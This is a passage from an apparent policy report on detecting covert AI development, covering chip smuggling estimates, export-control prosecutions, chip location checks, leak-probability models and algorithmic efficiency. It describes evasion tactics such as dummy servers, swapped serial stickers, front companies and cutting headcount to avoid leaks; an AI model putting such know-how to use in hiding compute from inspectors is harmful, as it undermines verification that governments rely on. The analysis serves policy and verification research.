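The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that re-export small batches from resellers, and cloud companies that act as fronts and buy in bulk. It also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock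 of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The estimates are close but not independent. Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's model. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, also starting from the CNAS figure. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

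Epoch AI's report implies that China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute almost exactly the same amount to China, so their figure probably leaves out smuggled chips. In the worldwide count, many of those chips must be listed under the foreign companies that first bought them or under unknown owners.

### The cases of late 2026

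New evidence has weakened one of the two big smuggling cases, the one involving Megaspeed. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. Without Megaspeed, Epoch AI's count of detected smuggling would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. However, Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the warehouses. Nvidia had also told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) says the Department of Justice is leading the investigation.

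Other reports suggest the count was too low. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more than the total in Epoch AI's list of known cases, although Grunewald notes that it's unclear how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

Prosecutors have also made progress in smuggling cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty to four counts under a plea agreement dated November 12. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant. In another case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges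 against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest of a company owner in California.

New cases have kept appearing, as one would expect if investigators had found only a quarter of the smuggling by the spring. This is evidence against the highest detection rates in Epoch AI's range, but it isn't enough to tell whether investigators had found 10% or 25%.

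These cases also show that public evidence can arrive late. The Super Micro indictment describes servers that reached China in April and May 2025, but prosecutors didn't bring charges until March 2026. US officials knew earlier. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. But outsiders relying on public evidence learned about the servers at least ten months after they arrived, which was long enough for the new owner to finish a training run.

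### Resale through third countries

Sales records identify the first buyer reliably, but the next one much less reliably. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors say the chips left the United States with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that didn't require export licenses at the time. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) describes a server that turned up in China after its maker had sent it to Malaysia.

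Observers can check whether a buyer has any use for what it ordered. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors say the buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a real estate deal. Observers can also check whether there is enough data center power to run the order. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred in total. The order was a warning sign that anyone with the sales figures could have noticed before the servers reached China.

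Inspections can fail if inspectors only count machines or read their labels. Having a machine run a calculation would reveal more. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were nonworking dummies and that the real servers were already in China. They also allege that Sun and others swapped serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

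Refusing to sell to a suspicious company may not stop it from getting chips. According to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after that, as reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Buyers in China leave records too. Yang (2026) reports on records showing that blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes this. Ordinary companies and universities create such records because they borrow money and account for their spending. A secret military program might not, so these records probably reveal more about China's commercial AI industry than about any hidden program.

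### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing any. Megaspeed put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies over the internet. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

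Chip records and satellite images can correctly identify a site and its owner but still mislead, because the chips' user may be in another country. An analyst who counts only the chips inside China will underestimate what Chinese developers can train, since they also use chips abroad.

Renting chips is less suitable for a government that wants to hide a program's existence. The provider knows who pays and can see how heavily the customer uses the chips. The country that hosts the data center can demand this information or shut the site down. A front company could hide the customer's name, but the program would still depend on foreigners who have reason to be curious about a very large account.

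The United States moved to restrict these arrangements on November 16, 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centers and chip exporters must now investigate whether anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the licenses.

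Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need the new licenses, which may be a weakness. Nine days after the announcement, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that both companies were Chinese-owned. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) adds that some of these US-based buyers had leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Finding out who ultimately controls a company is harder than checking its address and can take months.

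### Countries that make their own chips

Foreign sales records don't show chips that a state takes from its own factories. China is the main example, and outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips it makes.

Epoch AI's figures imply a rough ceiling of 900,000 H100-equivalents on China's own chip output through the end of 2025. By then, China had 1.1 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, of which about 220,000 were H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the export rules. Some of the rest were other legal imports, so China's own output must have been below the ceiling.

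To estimate output directly, analysts work from the factory:

working chips = wafers processed × chips per wafer × yield

Manufacturers keep their yield, the share of chips that work, secret, so analysts can only estimate a factory's output within a wide range. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers a month for AI chips and each wafer has room for 80. It makes 288,000 working chips a year at a yield of 30% and 576,000 at 60%. If analysts think the factory might also be processing twice as many wafers, the top of their range rises to about 1.15 million, four times the bottom. A secret program could take 100,000 of these chips, and the number left could still fall within that range.

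The number of wafers used for AI chips is uncertain because the same production lines can also make other chips, such as phone processors. Memory supply provides a separate check on estimates of AI chip output. If a country's chipmakers rely on memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, its imports and stockpiles of that memory limit how many AI chips they can finish. This check becomes weaker as the country learns to make its own memory.

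China has obtained AI chips even from the concentrated part of the supply chain. CNAS lists Huawei chips made by TSMC among China's sources of AI compute, and says TSMC was under investigation for its role in making them. So an observer could count all of TSMC's output and still be wrong about who received it.

Errors in these estimates also affect the analysis of individual buildings. Cottier and Bye's chip count at Horinger relied partly on estimates of Huawei's sales, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

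### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would let regulators follow chips after the first sale. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favors a method based on delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

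A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network delays could also explain it. IAPS considers this method feasible with software alone and relatively cheap.

CNAS suggests requiring foreign owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that the chips are not in China. Regulators would then learn which chips had stopped responding and who had bought them. They could count the missing chips instead of guessing a detection rate, as Epoch AI had to. They still wouldn't know where those chips were, or whether somebody had smuggled or unplugged them.

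No general requirement of this kind was in force in mid-November 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would create one, and lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic inspections could satisfy the law instead of a location signal, but Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require them to be random, so an owner might have time to prepare.

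The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that tracking is feasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about it.

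For now, the United States checks selected chip shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China. The devices can expose a smuggling route, but they provide no information about untracked shipments.

Even a strict version of the Chip Security Act would cover only part of the world's stock of AI chips. The committee's text applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it wouldn't help a foreign government find a secret American program. It also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already in China, and their owners have no reason to install software that reports the chips' location.

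## Staff, hiring and leaks

Sales records and satellite images can show how much compute a program might have and where it might be. To learn what the compute is for and what the models can do, outsiders depend much more on people who know about the program and the traces they leave when they change jobs, publish or talk.

### Who knows what

The workers who build and maintain the data center know where it is and roughly how much equipment it holds, but most of them don't need to know what the chips are computing. Job postings for electricians and cooling engineers reveal little except that someone is building something large, because ordinary data centers need these workers too.

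Researchers know the purpose of the work and how well it's going, though not always where the chips are. RAND, an American research organization, notes that algorithmic insights exist in people's heads as well as in code and documents, so they can leak through a conversation. The model file is easier to guard. The security researcher Sella Nevo says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most lab work doesn't require direct access to the full frontier model. A lab can therefore restrict the access needed to copy its best model to very few people, even if many more know what the model can do.

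Officials and suppliers know about the approvals, payments or deliveries they handle. At the Louisiana data center near Boyce, this group included at least five state senators. Officials and suppliers can often reveal that a program exists and where it is, but few could judge its technical results, and a supplier may not know who the real customer is.

### Hiring and silence as indicators

An agency that wants to watch researchers first needs to know how many there are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a range from thousands, counting only the technical staff of frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and chip company employees. Scher considers tens of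 thousands a reasonable overall figure, which is few enough for an intelligence agency to keep a list.

Inspectors can do some of the checking remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest that they use publications and social media to confirm who a site's important employees are, and compare the number of people in each role with what is normal. Outsiders without inspection rights can still follow moves between employers through professional profiles, patents and the affiliations listed on papers.

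Researchers who stop publishing are harder to interpret. Suppose an agency follows 20,000 researchers, and 5% of them, or 1,000 people, stop publishing every year because they retire, change careers or join a company that doesn't publish its results. A secret program that hired 100 from the list would raise the number to 1,100, well within the year-to-year variation an analyst would expect. The 100 would stand out only if they had something else in common, such as a narrow specialty or a move to the same city within a few months.

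Scher notes that the IAEA already collects and analyzes scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work, and he thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. But he expects monitoring of public research to work mainly against people who aren't hiding, such as researchers who break a ban for ideological reasons and publish their results.

### A secret laboratory in Shenzhen

A Chinese project to copy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines shows how much hiring can reveal. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 at a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Huawei was coordinating a wider effort involving thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

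Recruits to the project received identity cards in false names, and one veteran engineer found former ASML colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were working on. Employees on its semiconductor teams often slept on site during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks had limited access to phones.

Even so, the recruitment left public traces. Government policy documents listed signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for semiconductor experts working abroad. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with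 doctorates.

An analyst could have concluded from all this that China was trying hard to build such a machine, which was unsurprising given its public semiconductor goals. The traces didn't show how far the engineers had got. In April 2025, after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine, because the prototype had not produced a working chip by December.

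Reuters learned about the prototype from two people with knowledge of the project, whom it didn't identify as current or former staff. The story came out about six years after the recruitment drive began in 2019 and most of a year after the prototype was complete. It still gave foreign governments useful warning, because the official target for working chips was 2028 and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. An equally late leak from an AI program might come after the developer had trained and deployed the model.

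### A project at OpenAI

One American project leaked while work on it was still under way. In November 2023 reporters learned that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which could solve some grade-school math problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it an "unfortunate leak". The following July, reporters wrote that the project, now called Strawberry, was meant to improve models' reasoning, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering.

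The first reports of the project came ten months before the release, but it is unclear when the project started, so outsiders can't tell how long it stayed secret. The reports were right about the direction of the research but gave much less information about how capable the result would be. A foreign analyst would have had trouble separating the solid information from the speculation about superintelligence surrounding it. OpenAI also wasn't hiding its own existence or punishing leaks as a state would, so the case is weak evidence about how quickly a covert program would be discovered.

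### A formula for leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that faking the moon landings, for example, would have required too many people to stay hidden. His formula is:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years, and p is the chance that a given person reveals it in a year, deliberately or by accident. Each person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that from 1 gives φ, which Grimes treats as the expected number of leaks a year. The exponential then gives the chance of at least one leak in t years.

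To estimate p, he took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives a minimum:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret, which puts the chance of a leak at about 4.09 × 10^-6 per person per year, or one leak for every 245,000 person-years. He got almost the same rate from the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. His third case was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods, which about 500 people kept quiet for six years. Its rate is 2.45 × 10^-4, or one leak for every 4,100 person-years, which is about sixty times the PRISM rate.

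An AI program that has to stay secret for three years has a 0.12% chance of exposure with 100 people and the low rate (φ = 0.00041), and an 88% chance with 5,000 people and the high rate (φ = 0.71).

| People who know | Chance of exposure in three years, low rate | Chance of exposure in three years, high rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 88% |

At the low leak rate Grimes prefers, a program of 5,000 people has a 94% chance of staying hidden for three years. His work therefore doesn't prove that large groups can't keep secrets, though people often cite it as proof. His formula does support the weaker conclusion that, at any given leak rate, a small program is much safer from exposure than a large one.

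It also has technical flaws. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, the commenter nmrqip (2016) showed that the original version was wrong for groups that grow or shrink. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up φ over time. For a program that hires steadily, the corrected result is close to the one you get by using its average headcount.

Another flaw is that φ, being a probability, can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know. For 886,640 drug company employees, calculating in years gives a 95% chance of exposure after just over three years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calculated in weeks with nearly the same leak rate and got 45 weeks. The cap has a negligible effect on most of the table, but for 5,000 people at the high rate, a formula without it gives 97% instead of 88%.

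### Why the leak rate is so uncertain

The more serious objections concern the data. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that a leak rate calculated only from exposed secrets is a poor guide to secrets in general, because nobody can count the ones that never came out. If there are many, the true rate is lower. Grimes acknowledges the problem but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it, especially his decision to count everyone in an organization as knowing the secret. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the leak rate per informed person was thirty times higher than his estimate. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

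A count of the people who could expose a secret AI program should include colleagues who could stumble on the secret, as well as those who officially know it. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who observes that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing and that they were insiders who came across it. The number of such colleagues in an AI program depends on how well its managers separate the teams.

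Separation also makes each leak less informative. Grimes assumes that a single leak exposes everything, but an engineer who has seen one component, or a technician who has seen one hall, can reveal only part of the program. Hagen adds that people often don't believe leaks. If analysts needed two separate leaks before they took the 5,000-person program seriously, its chance of exposure would fall from 88% to 63% at the high rate, and from 6% to 0.2% at the low one.

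The formula also assumes that people leak independently. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses an idea from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if people have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it. Many employees have the same incentives, so a harsh new security law may silence all of them, and an accident or ethical scandal may give dozens a reason to talk at once.

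This makes complete secrecy more likely than the average leak rate suggests. If an analyst thinks a 5,000-person program is equally likely to have the low rate or the high one, the chance of exposure in three years is halfway between 6% and 88%, or 47%. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula gives a higher figure, 75%, because it ignores the possibility that everybody is well disciplined.

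Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. The three secrets Grimes studied lasted six, six and 25 years, and the Shenzhen project stayed out of the news for about six. A program that took thirty months from groundbreaking to a useful model could finish well before six years had passed. Governments that recruit sources inside a program may learn of it much sooner than the public, as Soviet intelligence did with the Manhattan Project.

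### Travel limits and the cost of talking

Proposals to encourage disclosure aim to make it less risky or more rewarding. Scher suggests a reward program modeled on the US securities regulator's, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. With a similar right in an AI agreement, employees wouldn't have to approach inspectors first.

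Some employees might talk because the work frightens them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts this of people involved in secret violations. The idea has some support from a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is far less dangerous than revealing a state secret, and a secret program would probably avoid hiring people who had signed.

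China is making it harder for its experts to leave. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that rules in force since September 15 bar citizens from leaving if officials consider them a potential threat to national technology security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026) describes the rules more narrowly, as applying to people whose illegal activities threaten national or industrial security.

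China separately restricts foreign travel by its leading AI experts. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that start-up founders, managers and top researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's permission even for short private trips abroad. The limits now also cover their spouses and children, and an offer of asylum for the whole family is less useful if the family can't travel together.

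Outsiders learned of the September rules as soon as they took effect, because the government applied them openly. Monitor says limits on individual experts had already applied to some leading researchers for years, so the public record doesn't clearly show how long those limits were in place before they were disclosed. A travel ban shows whom the government considers valuable, but it reveals little about secret programs, because the known bans cover well-known people at commercial companies. A ban on a capable researcher who no longer had any visible employer would be more informative.

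Tight security also keeps a program from hiring some of the people it wants. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China by some measures, so a secret American program might be unable to clear many of its preferred candidates. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota. A government that can stop its experts from leaving has less trouble with this, though it still has to persuade them to do good work.

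### Fewer people who need to know

AI systems are taking over some of the work of researchers and programmers, which could shrink the group most able to describe a secret program. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the American think tank IFP says that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. Anthropic found that its Claude models now clearly outperform people at speeding up model training, given the same amount of time.

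The evidence on choosing which experiments to run is less clear, but it points the same way. In an open-ended safety research project lasting five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, made a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

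This evidence doesn't show that the labs already need fewer people. Scher's lowest estimate still puts the technical staff of frontier AI companies in the thousands, and he says that humans remain important to the research. A company may also use automation to do more research with the same staff. A secret program has a stronger reason to cut its headcount, because fewer employees means fewer people who could leak. Reducing the number who know from 5,000 to 500 would lower the three-year chance of exposure from 88% to 29% at Grimes's high rate. The benefit is smaller if the program hires people first and replaces them later, since former employees remember what they worked on and may have less reason to keep quiet.

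An AI program that automates its research still needs people to install electrical transformers and deliver chips. A program with 50 researchers might need 2,000 construction workers, along with technicians, suppliers and officials, and any of them could reveal that the site exists. Few of them could explain what its models can do, so automation is likely to reduce leaks about the program's purpose and achievements well before it reduces leaks about the site's existence and location.

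## Algorithms, data and training results

Researchers' knowledge takes up very little space when written down. An algorithm can be a page of text, and an experiment's result may be one number. Even a trained model is small. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, described its V3 model as having 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive. The model's training text, 14.8 trillion word fragments, would fill roughly 60 terabytes, or three large hard drives.

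Satellites and customs inspections would not detect algorithms, data or training results. Data can leave more of a trace than algorithms because developers buy so much of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A secret program could avoid these suppliers by collecting text from the web or having existing models write it.

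### The experiments behind an idea

Finding a good idea takes much more equipment than storing it. DeepSeek's V3 report explains multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, in about a page of equations. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says the technique took a team several months and a lot of chip time to develop.

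The chips that run AI experiments need buildings and power, so a developer can hide what it is testing more easily than it can hide the equipment. An observer who finds the equipment still can't tell whether the experiments are working. A program that gets an idea from somebody else can skip most of the experiments behind it, so it needs fewer chips than the program that discovered it.

### How fast training gets cheaper

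Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, efficiency has risen tenfold. When efficiency grows by a factor g every year:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

For a long time the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an Epoch AI study of hundreds of models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain per year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's 2025 study found 6× a year with its main method and 20× with another. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, used only the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A weighted average of the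 trends gave 60×, or a halving every two months. A 2026 Epoch AI essay gives its author's guess as 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

The estimates vary this much because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Small samples can also produce absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold in a year. The 60× figure also measures how quickly followers catch up, so it includes gains from learning from a stronger model's output.

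The table shows what some of these rates would mean for a three-month training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 3× | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10× | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60× | 1,700 | 28 | Less than 1 |

After three years, the run would still need a multi-megawatt data center at 3× a year, but at 10× it would fit in a shipping container. The last row mainly shows why it is unwise to extrapolate the 60× rate for long.

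Better algorithms also reduce the cost of running a finished model, by an estimated threefold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). A secret program could therefore run more copies of a model on the same chips.

### What a secret tenfold gain would do

Suppose an observer correctly counts 20,000 H100-equivalents at a secret site, enough to perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. If the program's training method is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, it can train a model that rivals would need 200,000 H100-equivalents to train in the same time. Judging by chip count, the observer would rank the program far behind a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it could be well ahead.

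The program could instead use the tenfold gain to shrink. It could match the company's 100,000 H100-equivalents with 10,000, reducing its IT power from 130 megawatts to 13, close to the size at which cooling equipment stops standing out. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, and not knowing the type of chip adds about another factor of two in uncertainty. A secret tenfold gain would matter more than both errors combined.

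Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has seen such improvements from the inside, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Five 1.2× improvements and two 2× improvements would multiply to about 10×, but in practice improvements overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that several improvements combined gave a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7×.

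In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After accounting for compute and release date, they found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, efficiency could differ by a factor of more than 40. Microsoft ranked highest, but its small Phi models were trained partly on text generated by larger models. The comparison doesn't count the compute used to train those larger models, so it probably overstates how good Microsoft's methods were.

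Compute mattered much more for the best models, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to it. Counting chips is therefore more useful for judging who could build the world's most capable model than for judging whether a program could reach a fixed, dangerous level. But the sample contains only released models, so it can't show the effect of a method that a developer has used only internally.

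### Whether large gains need large compute

If new methods work equally well on small and large clusters, a small secret program benefits from all of them. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the historical gains came from methods that do not. They trained small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time to measure how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

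They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so the researchers extended the trend to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
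| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× |
| Other changes, whose gains don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on compute make up 88% of the total. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, total progress might have been only 20×. If future methods follow the same pattern, a developer with few chips will gain much less from them than a developer with many.

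*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When T is 10, improving A from 10 to 100 leaves capability at 100. When T is 100, the same improvement raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000.

The evidence has large gaps. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusion concerns training runs about 100,000 times as large. In its own 2024 study, Epoch AI looked for changes in how performance scales with compute and judged them negligible, but its data came from existing models rather than controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data, and they left out recent advances in training models to reason. Their total is also smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for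 2012 to 2023.

Training has also become more efficient at a fixed, fairly modest scale. According to Epoch AI's essay, gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model, far outperforms GPT-3, from 2020, on a test of general knowledge, with about the same training compute. Such comparisons imply an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. A thousand H100s could train GPT-3 in about nine days. But gpt-oss-20b may have learned from larger OpenAI models, and a secret program would need a similar source of help.

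Some researchers expect a method that needs so little compute that it would work on modest hardware. They often point to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute was growing. Researchers with few chips would have more reason to look for other kinds. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if efficiency keeps improving, developers will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. It says limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

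The brain shows that very efficient learning is physically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will soon work out how to do it on chips. A small program would also have trouble recognizing its best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method may look unimpressive until someone tries it at scale, and Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who saw many ideas fail when his team scaled them up. Small experiments are sometimes enough, though. The Transformer's growing advantage was visible in experiments with models of under 30 million parameters, which almost any university could run.

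Automated research could speed up the search without any new buildings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems improving their successors while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency gains, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest would be the bottleneck.

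### DeepSeek

DeepSeek shows how far outsiders can misjudge a developer even when it publishes its methods. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024. That December it released V3 with the model file and a detailed report.

According to the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", training the model took 2.788 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the full cost of developing the model.

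DeepSeek's stated compute is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. This shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but it doesn't prove them. Amodei points out that outsiders can check the model's size but not how much text it trained on.

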